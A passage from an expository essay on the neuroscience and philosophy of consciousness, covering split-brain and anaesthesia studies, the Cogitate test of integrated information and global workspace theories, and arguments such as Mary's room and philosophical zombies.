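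Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this picture in *Split brain* (2017). They confirmed that two patients could not compare objects shown on opposite sides of the visual field. But wherever an object appeared, both patients could report that something was there and identify it well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This held even when they were confident that they had seen the object. Pinto's group concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that two perceivers could produce the same results if one hemisphere cued the other about what it had seen, for instance through a small movement of the eyes or face.

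Pinto and researchers with different views later agreed in a review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), that nobody yet has enough evidence to say whether these patients have one stream of consciousness or two. They suggested asking each hemisphere to freely choose one of several things to imagine, and using a brain scanner to read both choices. If a patient has two independent minds, the choices should often differ.

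Unity after a split-brain operation could have an ordinary physical explanation, though Pinto's conclusion might appeal to believers in an indivisible soul. The operation leaves many connections below the cortex intact, and a small fraction of the connections between the hemispheres may be enough to keep a mind unified. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested a man who had kept only the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. Patients with a complete cut showed the usual deficits, but he performed as if his whole corpus callosum were intact.

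### Measuring consciousness as it comes and goes

Anaesthesia and deep sleep remove nearly all experience, which raises the question of what the brain stops doing. In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013), Casali, Gosseries and colleagues started from the idea that a conscious brain is both integrated, meaning its areas affect one another, and differentiated, meaning they do different things. They measured both at once with the perturbational complexity index (PCI).

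To measure the perturbational complexity index (PCI), researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull to stimulate a patch of cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next 300 milliseconds. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex responded and when, writes the result as a grid of ones and zeros, and compresses the grid as it would a file. The PCI measures how hard the grid is to compress, adjusted for the proportion of ones and zeros. The grid compresses well if the response dies out locally, which leaves it mostly empty, or if the whole cortex responds in the same way, which makes it full but repetitive. Only a response that is both widespread and varied gives a high score.

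Casali and colleagues found these ranges:

| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake (32 people) | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep, early in the night | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 0.23–0.31 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol | 0.13–0.30 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 0.12–0.31 |
| Lighter sedation with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
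| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |

Locked-in patients are fully aware but almost completely paralysed, so their scores show that the index was not just tracking movement. When the researchers gave a sleeping volunteer a stronger pulse, much of the cortex responded but the score rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, so the index was not tracking the amount of brain activity either. One sleeper scored 0.46 during REM sleep and, on waking, reported a dream.

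In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) found a cutoff that sorted conscious from unconscious conditions without error in 150 people who could report on their experience. The same cutoff classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of 43 vegetative patients as conscious. Those nine may have been conscious, but they had no way to report it. A smaller worry about the 150 is that someone who wakes and reports nothing may have had an experience and forgotten it.

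Experimenters can also rouse anaesthetised animals by stimulating the brain. In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) anaesthetised two macaques and stimulated the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. When they applied a current at 50 pulses a second near the centre of a region called the central lateral thalamus, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked and reached out. Other frequencies did not reliably have this effect. Over 261 blocks of stimulation, signs of arousal rose when the current came on and fell when it went off. Firing in the deep layers of one of the two cortical areas they recorded from also rose towards its waking pattern.

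Stimulating the same region can have the opposite effect. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which stimulation at certain frequencies disrupted consciousness in an awake primate. The macaque study is strong evidence about what controls wakefulness but somewhat weaker evidence about experience, because a monkey can't say what it felt and vegetative patients also open their eyes.

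### Awareness that nobody could see

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who was in a vegetative state five months after a severe brain injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, each request produced brain activity like that of healthy volunteers doing the same thing. It is hard to see how she could have done this without understanding the instructions.

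Other patients have responded as she did. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from six centres. Of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded in a scanner or on an electrical recording. Slightly more than half of those 60 had already shown some sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. The rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different patients, so 25% isn't a good estimate for unresponsive patients in general.

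The tests also miss many conscious patients. Of 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

The researchers discovered that these seemingly unconscious patients had active minds by finding brain tissue that still worked and responded differently to different requests. Nobody has shown a patient following such commands without matching brain activity. The cases therefore support dualism less than they may seem to.

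### Does the brain produce experience or let it through?

William James accepted that thought depends on the brain, but in *Human Immortality* (1898) he denied that this settles whether the brain produces it. A kettle has a productive function, because it makes steam. A prism or a piece of coloured glass has a transmissive function, because it alters light that comes from somewhere else. Breaking the glass changes the light that comes through, even though the glass isn't the source. James suggested that the brain might transmit consciousness in this way. He answered the complaint that nobody understands how this could work by pointing out that nobody understands how a brain could produce consciousness either.

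Henri Bergson had made a similar point two years earlier, using the example of a coat hanging on a nail. The coat falls if someone pulls the nail out, but that does not mean we can work out the coat's shape from the nail's. Idealists have since taken up versions of the filter idea, and Koch has drawn on it too.

James was right that consciousness could, logically, depend on the brain even if the brain only transmits it. But we can check that coloured glass transmits light by going outside and looking at the sun. No one has been able to observe consciousness apart from the brain, so we have to judge the two accounts by how well each predicts what we do observe.

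Bergson's picture fits this evidence poorly. It leads us to expect that severe brain damage would make the mind disappear from view, but not that a current through one centimetre of tissue would change how a face looks without changing how the furniture looks. James's comparison of the brain to coloured glass fits better, because the colour of the glass affects the colour of the light. A filter theorist can say that the brain similarly shapes everything that comes through it, including faces, colours and dreams.

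The numbers below are invented to show how much this helps, and only the reasoning matters. Suppose we begin by thinking production (which here includes property dualism) and filtering equally likely. Let E be the evidence that experience depends on the brain in fine detail, and suppose E is 90% likely if production is true.

- A loose filter theory, like Bergson's nail, makes E only 10% likely. The odds move to 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1 in favour of production.
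- A detailed filter theory, on which the brain shapes every feature of experience, also makes E 90% likely. The odds stay at 1 to 1.

So fine-grained dependence favours production only to the extent that the filter hypothesis fails to predict it. But switching to the detailed version of the filter hypothesis after seeing the results doesn't remove the evidence for production. Suppose that, before seeing them, we would have given the detailed version 20% of the filter hypothesis's probability and the loose version 80%. Then the filter hypothesis as a whole made E 26% likely (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and the odds move to about 3.5 to 1 in favour of production.

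The same rule applies to physicalists. In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Karl Lashley thought that memory in rats depended more on how much cortex they had than on which part. A physicalist of that time might have given E much less than 90%. No one knows the real ratio, and I suspect most people's guesses depend on how natural they find the detailed filter theory.

That theory has a problem not reflected in the numbers. James wanted to leave room for life after death, but if the brain supplies the colours, the faces and the ability to imagine them, it is unclear what would survive death, or why anyone should consider what remained a person.

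### Less brain activity, more experience?

Evidence can favour the filter hypothesis over the production hypothesis only if the filter hypothesis predicts something different. The obvious candidate is that experience should sometimes become richer when the brain is less active, because the filter has opened.

In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues injected 30 volunteers with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and scanned their brains. The volunteers had vivid, strange experiences, but the scans showed only decreases in blood flow and in a related signal. The largest decreases were in hubs such as the thalamus and parts of the cingulate cortex. Carhart-Harris's group mentioned Aldous Huxley's idea that the brain is a "reducing valve", by which they meant that some brain areas normally restrain others. The idealist Bernardo Kastrup has gone further and argued that the result is a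 serious problem for the view that brain activity produces experience.

This has several problems. These scanners measure blood, and psilocybin acts on serotonin receptors, some of which are in blood vessels, so a fall in blood flow doesn't necessarily mean that neurons are less active. In 1997 Franz Vollenweider's group measured the brain's use of glucose under psilocybin and found that it rose. That study differed in its timing and in how the drug was given, and it isn't clear which measurement is the better guide.

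More importantly, physicalists don't have to think that more brain activity means more experience. An epileptic seizure can involve intense activity without consciousness, and the strong pulse in Casali's sleeping volunteer set off a large response with a low PCI. Experience seems to depend instead on how varied the activity is. In 2017 Michael Schartner, Seth and others reported that brain signals under psilocybin, LSD and ketamine were more varied than in normal waking. Kastrup and the psychologist Edward Kelly objected that the increase was far too small to account for such dramatic experiences. Their objection is fair, although nobody knows how large an increase to expect.

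The filter hypothesis also has trouble explaining how the amount of brain activity relates to experience. Propofol reduces brain activity, and people under it usually experience nothing. If a reduction sometimes opens the filter and sometimes shuts it, a filter theorist has to predict which reductions will have which effect. Vivid experience while the brain had stopped working altogether would be a much better test, and some people believe that dying patients have had such experiences.

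## Controlled experiments on the neural correlates of consciousness

To find out which brain activity goes with a particular experience, such as seeing a face, experimenters need to compare occasions when a person has the experience with occasions when the same person doesn't, while keeping as much else as possible the same. Anaesthesia and head injuries don't give them enough control for this. Much of the search that Crick and Koch called for in 1990 has relied on such comparisons.

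### The same picture, seen and unseen

The usual design is called the contrastive method. An experimenter picks a stimulus that people sometimes see and sometimes miss, such as a very faint word, and shows it many times without changing it. After each showing, the person says whether they saw it. The experimenter then sorts the brain recordings into "seen" and "unseen" and looks for differences between them. The same light reached the eyes every time, so the differences should be related to seeing.

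Keeping the stimulus the same is difficult. Backward masking, a popular method, makes a word invisible by flashing a pattern right after it. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* that in older masking experiments, the pattern came sooner or lasted longer on the unseen trials. Some of the difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials could therefore have come from the pattern.

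Binocular rivalry avoids this problem. If one eye gets vertical stripes and the other gets horizontal ones, people usually see the two patterns alternate every few seconds rather than combine into a grid, although neither picture changes. Starting in the late 1980s, Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues studied rivalry in monkeys, because they could record from single neurons while the animal's perception switched.

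A monkey can't describe what it sees, so the researchers trained each animal to use one lever for one picture and a second lever for the other. They included trials where the picture actually changed, to check that the animal was reporting correctly. They also lowered the contrast of one eye's picture and found that the monkeys' switching between pictures changed much as it does in people. Then, for a given neuron, they found one picture that made it fire strongly and another that did not, showed one to each eye, and checked whether the firing rose and fell with the animal's reports.

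In V1 and V2, the first parts of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, only about a fifth of the neurons changed their firing in line with the animal's reports of what it saw. The share was about two-fifths in the intermediate areas V4 and MT, where some neurons fired more when the animal was not seeing the picture that normally made them fire most. In the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to complex things such as faces, the share was about nine-tenths.

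Most neurons in V1 kept responding to a picture that the monkey apparently did not see, which is good evidence that their firing isn't enough for experience. It is weaker evidence that experience happens in the inferior temporal cortex, because the neurons there might only follow a switch that happens elsewhere. The result for V1 also depends on how its activity is measured. In 2008 Alexander Maier and colleagues made a pattern disappear from a monkey's view and found that the scanner signal from V1 fell sharply while the firing of its neurons hardly changed. Someone who had only scanned the animal would have concluded that V1 activity follows experience closely.

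### When the report gets in the way

Logothetis's monkeys had to choose a lever and move an arm. People in a contrastive experiment have to notice that they saw the word, remember it and press a button. All of this happens on seen trials but little of it on unseen ones, so the comparison picks it up along with the experience. Stockart and colleagues add that arousal, attention and expectation differ before the stimulus appears. The method therefore finds the correlate mixed with its prerequisites and consequences.

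In 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues tried to separate the brain activity involved in seeing from the activity involved in reporting it, by tracking what people saw without asking them. They showed people stripes drifting left in one eye and right in the other, which made their perception switch between the two. People's eyes follow moving stripes and repeatedly jump back, so the direction of these movements showed which set they were seeing. In other trials, one picture was brighter, and pupil size showed which picture they were seeing. When people pressed buttons to report the switches, a scanner showed extra activity at the front of the brain. When they only watched, most of that frontal activity disappeared, while activity in visual and parietal areas, further back, remained.

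Another way to avoid reports is to show people a shape that is irrelevant to their task. In a design that Stockart and colleagues describe, people first do a task on one part of a display and fail to notice a shape elsewhere. The experimenter then tells them about the shape, and they repeat the task, now seeing the shape but not needing it. Finally, the shape becomes part of the task. In 2014 Michael Pitts and colleagues used this design to test two popular candidates for the correlate of consciousness, fast gamma-band activity and a later brainwave called the P3. Both appeared to depend on people having to do something with the shape, rather than on seeing it. Gamma activity is close to what Crick and Koch had proposed in the early 1990s, so this result counted against their original idea.

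These results persuaded some researchers that the front of the brain deals with reporting and thinking about experiences rather than having them. But the frontal activity may not have gone away entirely. In 2022 Elaheh Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues also found that the overall frontal response to visible pictures vanished when people did not have to report them, but they could still tell from the detailed pattern of frontal activity whether a person had seen the picture. Stockart and colleagues say that electrodes in monkeys that made no report have likewise picked up prefrontal contributions that scanners had missed.

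Experiments that don't ask people to report what they see still depend on reports for calibration. Researchers trust the eye movements because they matched what people said in earlier trials. Ned Block has also argued that people in a scanner may notice and think about the switches in what they see even when nobody asks.

Workspace theorists have a deeper reason for caution. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who developed the neuronal version of the theory, hold that information broadcast across the brain reaches the speech systems, so being able to report something is a key sign that it was conscious. On their view, a person in a no-report experiment does not report the stripes but still could. If being conscious of something just is having it available in this way, no experiment can remove the availability and keep the experience. Someone who thinks, like Block, that people can experience more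 than they can report will see availability as another consequence of experience that experiments should remove. The experiments alone don't settle who is right, because the two sides disagree about what they should hold constant.

### Koch's bet

In 1998, at a conference in Bremen, Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years someone would find a signature of consciousness in the brain. Two decades later, neither could remember the exact terms, but the journalist Per Snaprud had interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet and still had the tape. According to Snaprud's article in New Scientist (2018), the signature had to be "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", probably fewer than ten. An intrinsic property could be a neuron's pattern of firing or the genes that regulate its chemistry.

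This was a lot to expect, and the simple candidates did badly. Crick and Koch had once favoured the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex. In a case described in 2014, doctors stimulated a woman's claustrum and she stared blankly, apparently unconscious, until they stopped. But another patient remained fully conscious after encephalitis destroyed his claustrum. By 2018 Koch favoured a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, based on integrated information theory (IIT). Chalmers objected that the theory's measure, phi, is a property of a network, not of particular neurons. Koch conceded that there was probably no "magical" property inside special cells.

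Koch settled his lost bet with Chalmers in New York in June 2023, handing him a bottle of Madeira on stage. Anil Seth wrote in Nautilus' *Finding the Neural Correlates of Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* (2023) that Koch was keen to renew the bet for another 25 years.

Koch lost the bet because nobody had found the signature by the deadline, which doesn't show that there isn't one. The original terms were about a small number of special neurons, so he could have lost even if a theory of networks had turned out to be right. Chalmers told WYSO (2023), a public radio station, that he was "fundamentally optimistic about a solution" to the larger problem but expected it to take a while.

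### Choosing a method and getting a theory

Koch had plenty of theories to consider. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that researchers still took more than 20 seriously, and the leading ones all had experiments in their favour.

In 2022, Itay Yaron, Lucia Melloni, Michael Pitts and Liad Mudrik published ConTraSt, a database of 412 experiments whose authors had interpreted the results in terms of at least one of four leading theories. They could predict from an experiment's methods alone whether it would support a particular theory. For example, supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) tended to compare whole states, such as sleep and waking, while supporters of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) tended to compare seen and unseen stimuli.

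Researchers can design experiments that favor their own theories without meaning to. A researcher who thinks that consciousness involves broadcasting information for use in speech and action will naturally give people a task and ask them what they saw. Tasks and questions activate the front of the brain, where the researcher expected to find activity, but they would do so even if the theory were false. The remedy is for researchers with rival theories to agree on an experiment and write down what each expects before anyone sees the data.

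### Two theories in one experiment

The Cogitate consortium tested IIT and GNWT against each other and published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Proponents of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance on which results would count as a pass or a failure. Teams with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data.

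The experiment involved 256 people and three ways of recording brain activity. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen and locates activity well. They recorded another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and times activity much more precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. All the participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, which faced different ways and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they watched for two targets. When the targets were a certain face and a certain object, for example, the letters didn't matter to the task.

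Participants clearly saw every stimulus, so this was not a contrastive experiment. The reasoning was that if some kind of brain activity is necessary for experience, it should appear whenever someone is clearly having one. If it doesn't appear, that is evidence against the theory that requires it, and a faint stimulus can't explain the absence.

| | IIT's proponents expected | GNWT's proponents expected | Result |
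|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain carries information about the picture | Mainly the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | The prefrontal cortex too | The back carried all the features tested. The front carried the category (face or object), but little or nothing about which way a face pointed or which individual item it was |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the picture is visible, at the back | A brief burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture. The front responded when the picture appeared but not when it went |
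| Which areas work in step | Early and later visual areas, throughout | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The measure agreed in advance supported neither. A second measure found brief links of both kinds |

The missing response when the picture disappeared is the worst result for GNWT. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the expected pattern of one burst at the start and another at the end. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. A picture vanishing is a change in what someone sees, and workspace theorists had agreed beforehand that the workspace should register it. That agreement weakens a reply they could make, that people had no reason to care about a blank screen.

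IIT's proponents had expected visual areas to stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, but those areas did not. The prediction is central to IIT because the theory holds that the connections among neurons determine the experience. However, the test was less thorough than the one for GNWT, because the patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas V1 and V2, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Information about which way a face pointed also faded from the back of the brain after about half a second, which is awkward for IIT because people presumably went on seeing the face point that way.

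IIT's successes are weaker evidence for it than they seem. One would expect visual areas to carry information about faces even if all their work were unconscious, and several other theories predict the same thing. Ferrante and colleagues note that the weak results for the prefrontal cortex also count against those higher-order theories on which this region supplies the content of what we see. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, treats the outcome as a lesson more about measurements than about theories.

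Cogitate did not record from single neurons. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), another group sets out experiments on monkeys and mice that may soon close some of the gaps in the measurements.

### Was it worth the trouble?

Before the results came in, the consortium had accepted that theorists could respond to contrary findings by changing their claims about the brain while keeping the core of their theory. Adrian Owen, who led the study of the woman who imagined playing tennis, and Melvyn Goodale argue that this way of avoiding refutation is typical of the field in *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?*, published in *Neuron* in October 2026. The paper's working title was "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit", according to Highfield (2026) in *Are grand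 theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*

Goodale and Owen complain that the grand theories are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively", and that when a prediction fails, theorists call it an implementation problem and keep the theory. The discovery that some apparently vegetative patients are aware, which no theory predicted, came from the practical question of whether a scanner could detect what a bedside examination missed. They add that physics also began with careful observations of things like falling bodies and electric currents.

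Goodale and Owen are right about the tennis study, but it is only one example. The perturbational complexity index, which can also detect possible awareness in unresponsive patients, did come from theory. Giulio Tononi, who helped develop it, had built IIT on the same idea about integration and differentiation. The index doesn't measure phi and could remain useful even if IIT were false, so its success does little to confirm the theory. But it shows that speculation about consciousness can lead researchers to build an instrument they might not otherwise have thought of. Goodale and Owen object only to theory that gets too far ahead of the data, and the disagreement is about how far that is.

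Seth has defended Cogitate twice. In 2023 he wrote that it was never going to refute either theory, because the theories try to explain different things and the experiment did not test the core claims of either. He saw its value in making theorists commit to predictions in advance, so that nobody could later pretend to have expected the results. He suggested that next time they should also say how confident they are in each prediction and how central it is to their theory. This would help with Goodale and Owen's complaint, since theorists would find it embarrassing to dismiss a prediction as a detail after calling it central.

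After the *Nature* paper came out, he wrote in Nautilus that he had learned most from the failed predictions. He also praised the independent labs and the public release of the data, which others can use whatever they think of the two theories. He doubted that the main proponents would change their minds, but he repeated a point made by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, an adviser to the project, that such contests can be worthwhile if everyone else changes theirs.

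This is a good defence of the experiment, but it is less reassuring about the theories. If nobody knows how to test their core claims, more experiments of the same kind could continue to count against both theories without ruling out either.

Alternatively, the theorists may share a mistake. Francis Fallon and Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, argue in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that the field is at an impasse because it assumes that waking life is a continuous "stream" of conscious representations. William James made the idea of a stream famous in 1890. The psychologist Susan Blackmore had earlier suggested in *There is no stream of consciousness* that the study of consciousness may have gone wrong by starting from this idea.

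Cogitate relied on the seemingly obvious assumption that someone who looks at a face for a second and a half experiences it for that whole time. IIT's proponents therefore looked for activity lasting that long, and GNWT's proponents looked for a signal at the end to mark the change. If experience is patchier than that, both may have been looking for the neural basis of a continuous experience that didn't occur. In a separate experiment, the consortium used a surprise memory test to check that people were conscious of the pictures, but remembering a face doesn't show how long someone experienced it.

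Theorists could use gaps in experience to excuse almost any failed prediction. A workspace theorist could say that there was no burst of activity at the end because nobody experienced the picture going away. Testing this would require a way to find out when people are experiencing a picture without relying on the brain signals in question. The obvious way is to ask them, but that brings back the problems with reports.

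There may also be no single correlate to find. Biyu He, in *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness*, argues that even within vision, the brain areas involved and their timing vary with the circumstances. Crick and Koch had hoped that all forms of consciousness would share one mechanism or a few. If Biyu He is right, two experiments could give conflicting results about the front of the brain and both be correct for the conditions they tested.

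### From correlation to identity

Even if someone solved all these problems and found neural activity that occurred when, and only when, a person saw red, that activity might only accompany the experience. Steven Miller distinguishes the neural correlates of consciousness from its neural constitution, the activity that makes up an experience.

Lightning, an example the philosopher Ullin Place used in 1956, helps show the difference between a process and its prerequisites and consequences. The build-up of electric charge in a cloud, the discharge that follows, and thunder all accompany lightning. The build-up is a prerequisite, the thunder is a consequence, and the discharge is the lightning itself, so no further law is needed to add lightning to the discharge. Identity theorists hold that seeing red is a neural process in the same sense.

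Churchland's case for an identity of this kind rested on simplicity and a comparison with heat. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999) instead imagine some historians who study Mark Twain and others who study Samuel Clemens. When they compare notes, they find that the two lives match event for event. It is much more reasonable to conclude that one man had two names than that two men did everything together. Once the historians accept this, it no longer makes sense to ask why Twain was always where Clemens was. Block and Stalnaker argue that some correlations likewise make most sense if the correlated things are one and the same.

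The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that an identity can't explain a correlation, because a correlation needs two things and an identity leaves only one. We therefore can't infer an identity in the way we infer a cause from its effects. Kim seems right about the word "explain", but his objection doesn't weaken the argument much, because the historians were still right to conclude that there was one man. A bigger difficulty is that the historians could check their conclusion by looking for a photograph, or for a grave with the wrong number of bodies in it, while no such check would distinguish an identity from a property dualist's law.

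Experiments can at least rule out some proposed identities between experiences and brain processes. If seeing red is a certain brain process, neither can occur without the other. So if a brainwave disappears when people stop reporting a shape that they still see, that brainwave can't be their experience of the shape.

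## Thought experiments against physicalism, and the replies

No experiment can show whether pain is identical to a brain process or only linked to it by a law of nature, so philosophers have tried to settle the question by argument. The best-known arguments against physicalism start from something that a person who knew every physical fact apparently still couldn't explain, know or rule out. Most of these arguments are meant to show that consciousness is not physical.

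### Why pain feels the way it does

In the early 1970s the philosopher Saul Kripke challenged the claim that pain is simply the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever the right process turns out to be. He argued that a true identity holds in every possible world, yet we seem able to imagine pain without C-fibres. When we seem to imagine heat without moving molecules, we are really imagining something else that causes the same sensation. Kripke argued that this explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. He concluded that pain is not C-fibre firing.

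Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, drew a weaker conclusion from the same intuition. In outline, he argued:

1. Our concept of heat is a concept of what heat does, such as making mercury expand. Physics explains how moving molecules do this, so nothing about heat remains unexplained.
2. Our concept of pain includes what pain does, such as making us avoid sharp objects, but also how it feels.
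3. Nothing about C-fibre firing explains why it should feel like that.
4. So even if pain is C-fibre firing, this identity leaves an explanatory gap.

Levine did not think the gap shows that physicalism is false. He considered the reply that some facts have no explanation. Nobody can derive the gravitational constant from deeper laws, for example, and this doesn't bother physicists much. Levine answered that we expect unexplained facts in fundamental physics, but pain occurs only in highly organised systems, and physicalists normally expect to explain what happens in such systems by how their parts work.

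David Chalmers turned a similar thought into an argument against physicalism. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, states it like this:

1. A physical account can explain only structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

To conclude that consciousness is non-physical, Chalmers needs the further premise that anything physics can't explain isn't physical. He thinks physics explains only structure and function because physicists describe particles and fields by where they are, how they change and how they affect one another. One can derive a great deal from such a description, including chemistry and the behaviour of cells, but all of it is more structure and function. He expects this to remain true of any future physics, because physicists introduce new properties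 to explain the same sorts of events.

Functionalists mostly reject the claim that explaining functions isn't enough to explain experience. *Function and Phenomenology* (1995), a reply to Chalmers, treats the hard problem as the empirical task of discovering which neural functions constitute experience. Churchland doubts that anyone has defined experience well enough to say that the functions leave it out. For example, Elizabeth Anscombe thought that we know the position of our limbs without any feeling of it, whereas Churchland thinks that clenched fingers feel different from unclenched ones. Their disagreement is a good reason for caution about borderline cases. But Chalmers's argument needs only one clear case, and Churchland accepts that there are some, such as the pain of a brick landing on a bare foot.

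### What Mary learns

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagined a man called Fred who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time, because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Scientists could learn every physical fact about Fred's eyes and brain and still wonder what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons could then give other people Fred's colour vision, those people would expect to find out. Jackson inferred that the physical facts had left something out.

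His more famous example uses ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. One day she leaves and sees something red. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, puts the argument roughly as follows:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
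2. She doesn't know every fact about them, because she learns something about them when she leaves.
3. So there are facts about other people that are not physical.

Jackson talks about other people's experiences because Mary had no experience of red while she was in the room. There were no facts about it for her to miss, so a physicalist can agree that she didn't know any. But other people had been seeing red all along, and Jackson thinks she would realise that she had never known what this was like for them.

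Churchland replied that experiencing a colour requires certain wiring and activity in the visual cortex, and that nobody should expect Mary to produce this activity by reading about it. She argued that Jackson's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, because if Mary's deficit has an ordinary physical explanation, it doesn't show that science can't explain colour experience. Churchland is right that physicalists should expect Mary not to see red in her room, but Jackson never denied this. His premise was that there was a fact she didn't know, and it is odd that someone should have to be in a particular brain state to know a physical fact, when a botanist can know all about photosynthesis without being able to photosynthesise.

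Churchland's husband, Paul, thought that the argument used "know" in two senses, one for knowing truths and one for being acquainted with something. Jackson answered that the argument depends on whether Mary's knowledge is complete, not on what kind of knowledge it is. Paul Churchland also objected that the argument would refute dualism too. A dualist could lecture Mary about non-physical qualia over the same television, and she would still learn something when she left. Jackson replied that such lectures might tell her the whole physical story but not the whole dualist one. This is a fair answer, but it shows that the argument relies heavily on the assumption that lectures can convey every physical fact. A physicalist who rejects that assumption has to say which physical facts lectures can't convey, and why.

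David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow instead denied that Mary learns any fact when she leaves. According to their ability hypothesis, she gains the know-how to imagine and remember red, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill without learning a new fact about bicycles. Jackson replies with a case in which Mary has attended a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing a tomato, she thinks she knows what other people experience, then worries that she is generalising from one case, and finally decides that she does know. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so Jackson concludes that she must have been worrying about whether she had learned a fact.

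This is a good reply to the claim that Mary gains only abilities, though Jackson admits he can't prove that she gains more. But it doesn't rule out that Mary already knew, in different terms, the fact she is worrying about. For example, she may have known it as the fact that other people's brains go into a certain state when they look at tomatoes.

### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a creature physically identical to a conscious person, molecule for molecule, but without any experience. It would wince and complain of pain just as the person does. Chalmers doubts that there are any zombies, and thinks the laws of nature probably rule them out. The argument he made famous in the 1990s requires only that they could have existed under different laws:

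1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If they are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

In a more general version, P stands for the complete physical truth about the universe and Q for any truth about experience. Physicalism requires that P guarantee Q in every possible world, so it is false if P & ¬Q (P without Q) is possible. In Kripke's earlier version, if a zombie world is possible, God had more work to do after making everything physical.

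Churchland used an objection from Francis Crick to challenge the step from conceivable to possible. Someone might claim to imagine a world where gases stay cold even though their molecules move very fast, but this would be no reason to doubt that temperature is molecular motion. However, Chalmers needs a scenario that is conceivable in the sense that even ideal reasoning from the physical facts could not rule it out, and the cold gas isn't. If the fast molecules raise the mercury in thermometers and boil kettles, the gas is hot, and the only thing left to imagine missing is how it feels to someone.

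The comparison works better against the claim that zombies are conceivable at all. People who knew little physics could easily have thought they were conceiving of a cold gas with fast molecules, and we may be making the same mistake about zombies because we know little about the brain. Robert Van Gulick has similarly argued that zombies may stop being conceivable once someone has a good explanation of consciousness. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists will discover only more structure and function, which won't explain consciousness. But this reply repeats the argument from functions, so anyone who rejected that argument has little reason to accept the zombie argument. Jackson also thought it unwise to rely on zombies, because some people sincerely deny that they are possible. He noted that Robert Kirk, who had defended this kind of argument in 1974, had come to doubt it by 1979.

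Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They point out that chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, since nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of "water". Yet if Kripke is right about identities, water couldn't have been anything else. "Water is not H₂O" was therefore conceivable but impossible, and the same might be true of "this brain state occurs without pain". Philosophers call an identity like that of water and H₂O a posteriori, meaning that we can learn it only from experience.

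In one of his two replies, which he also makes about genes, Chalmers argues that the physical facts would let someone deduce that water is H₂O, but not that a brain state is a pain. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that someone could deduce even the truth about water this way.

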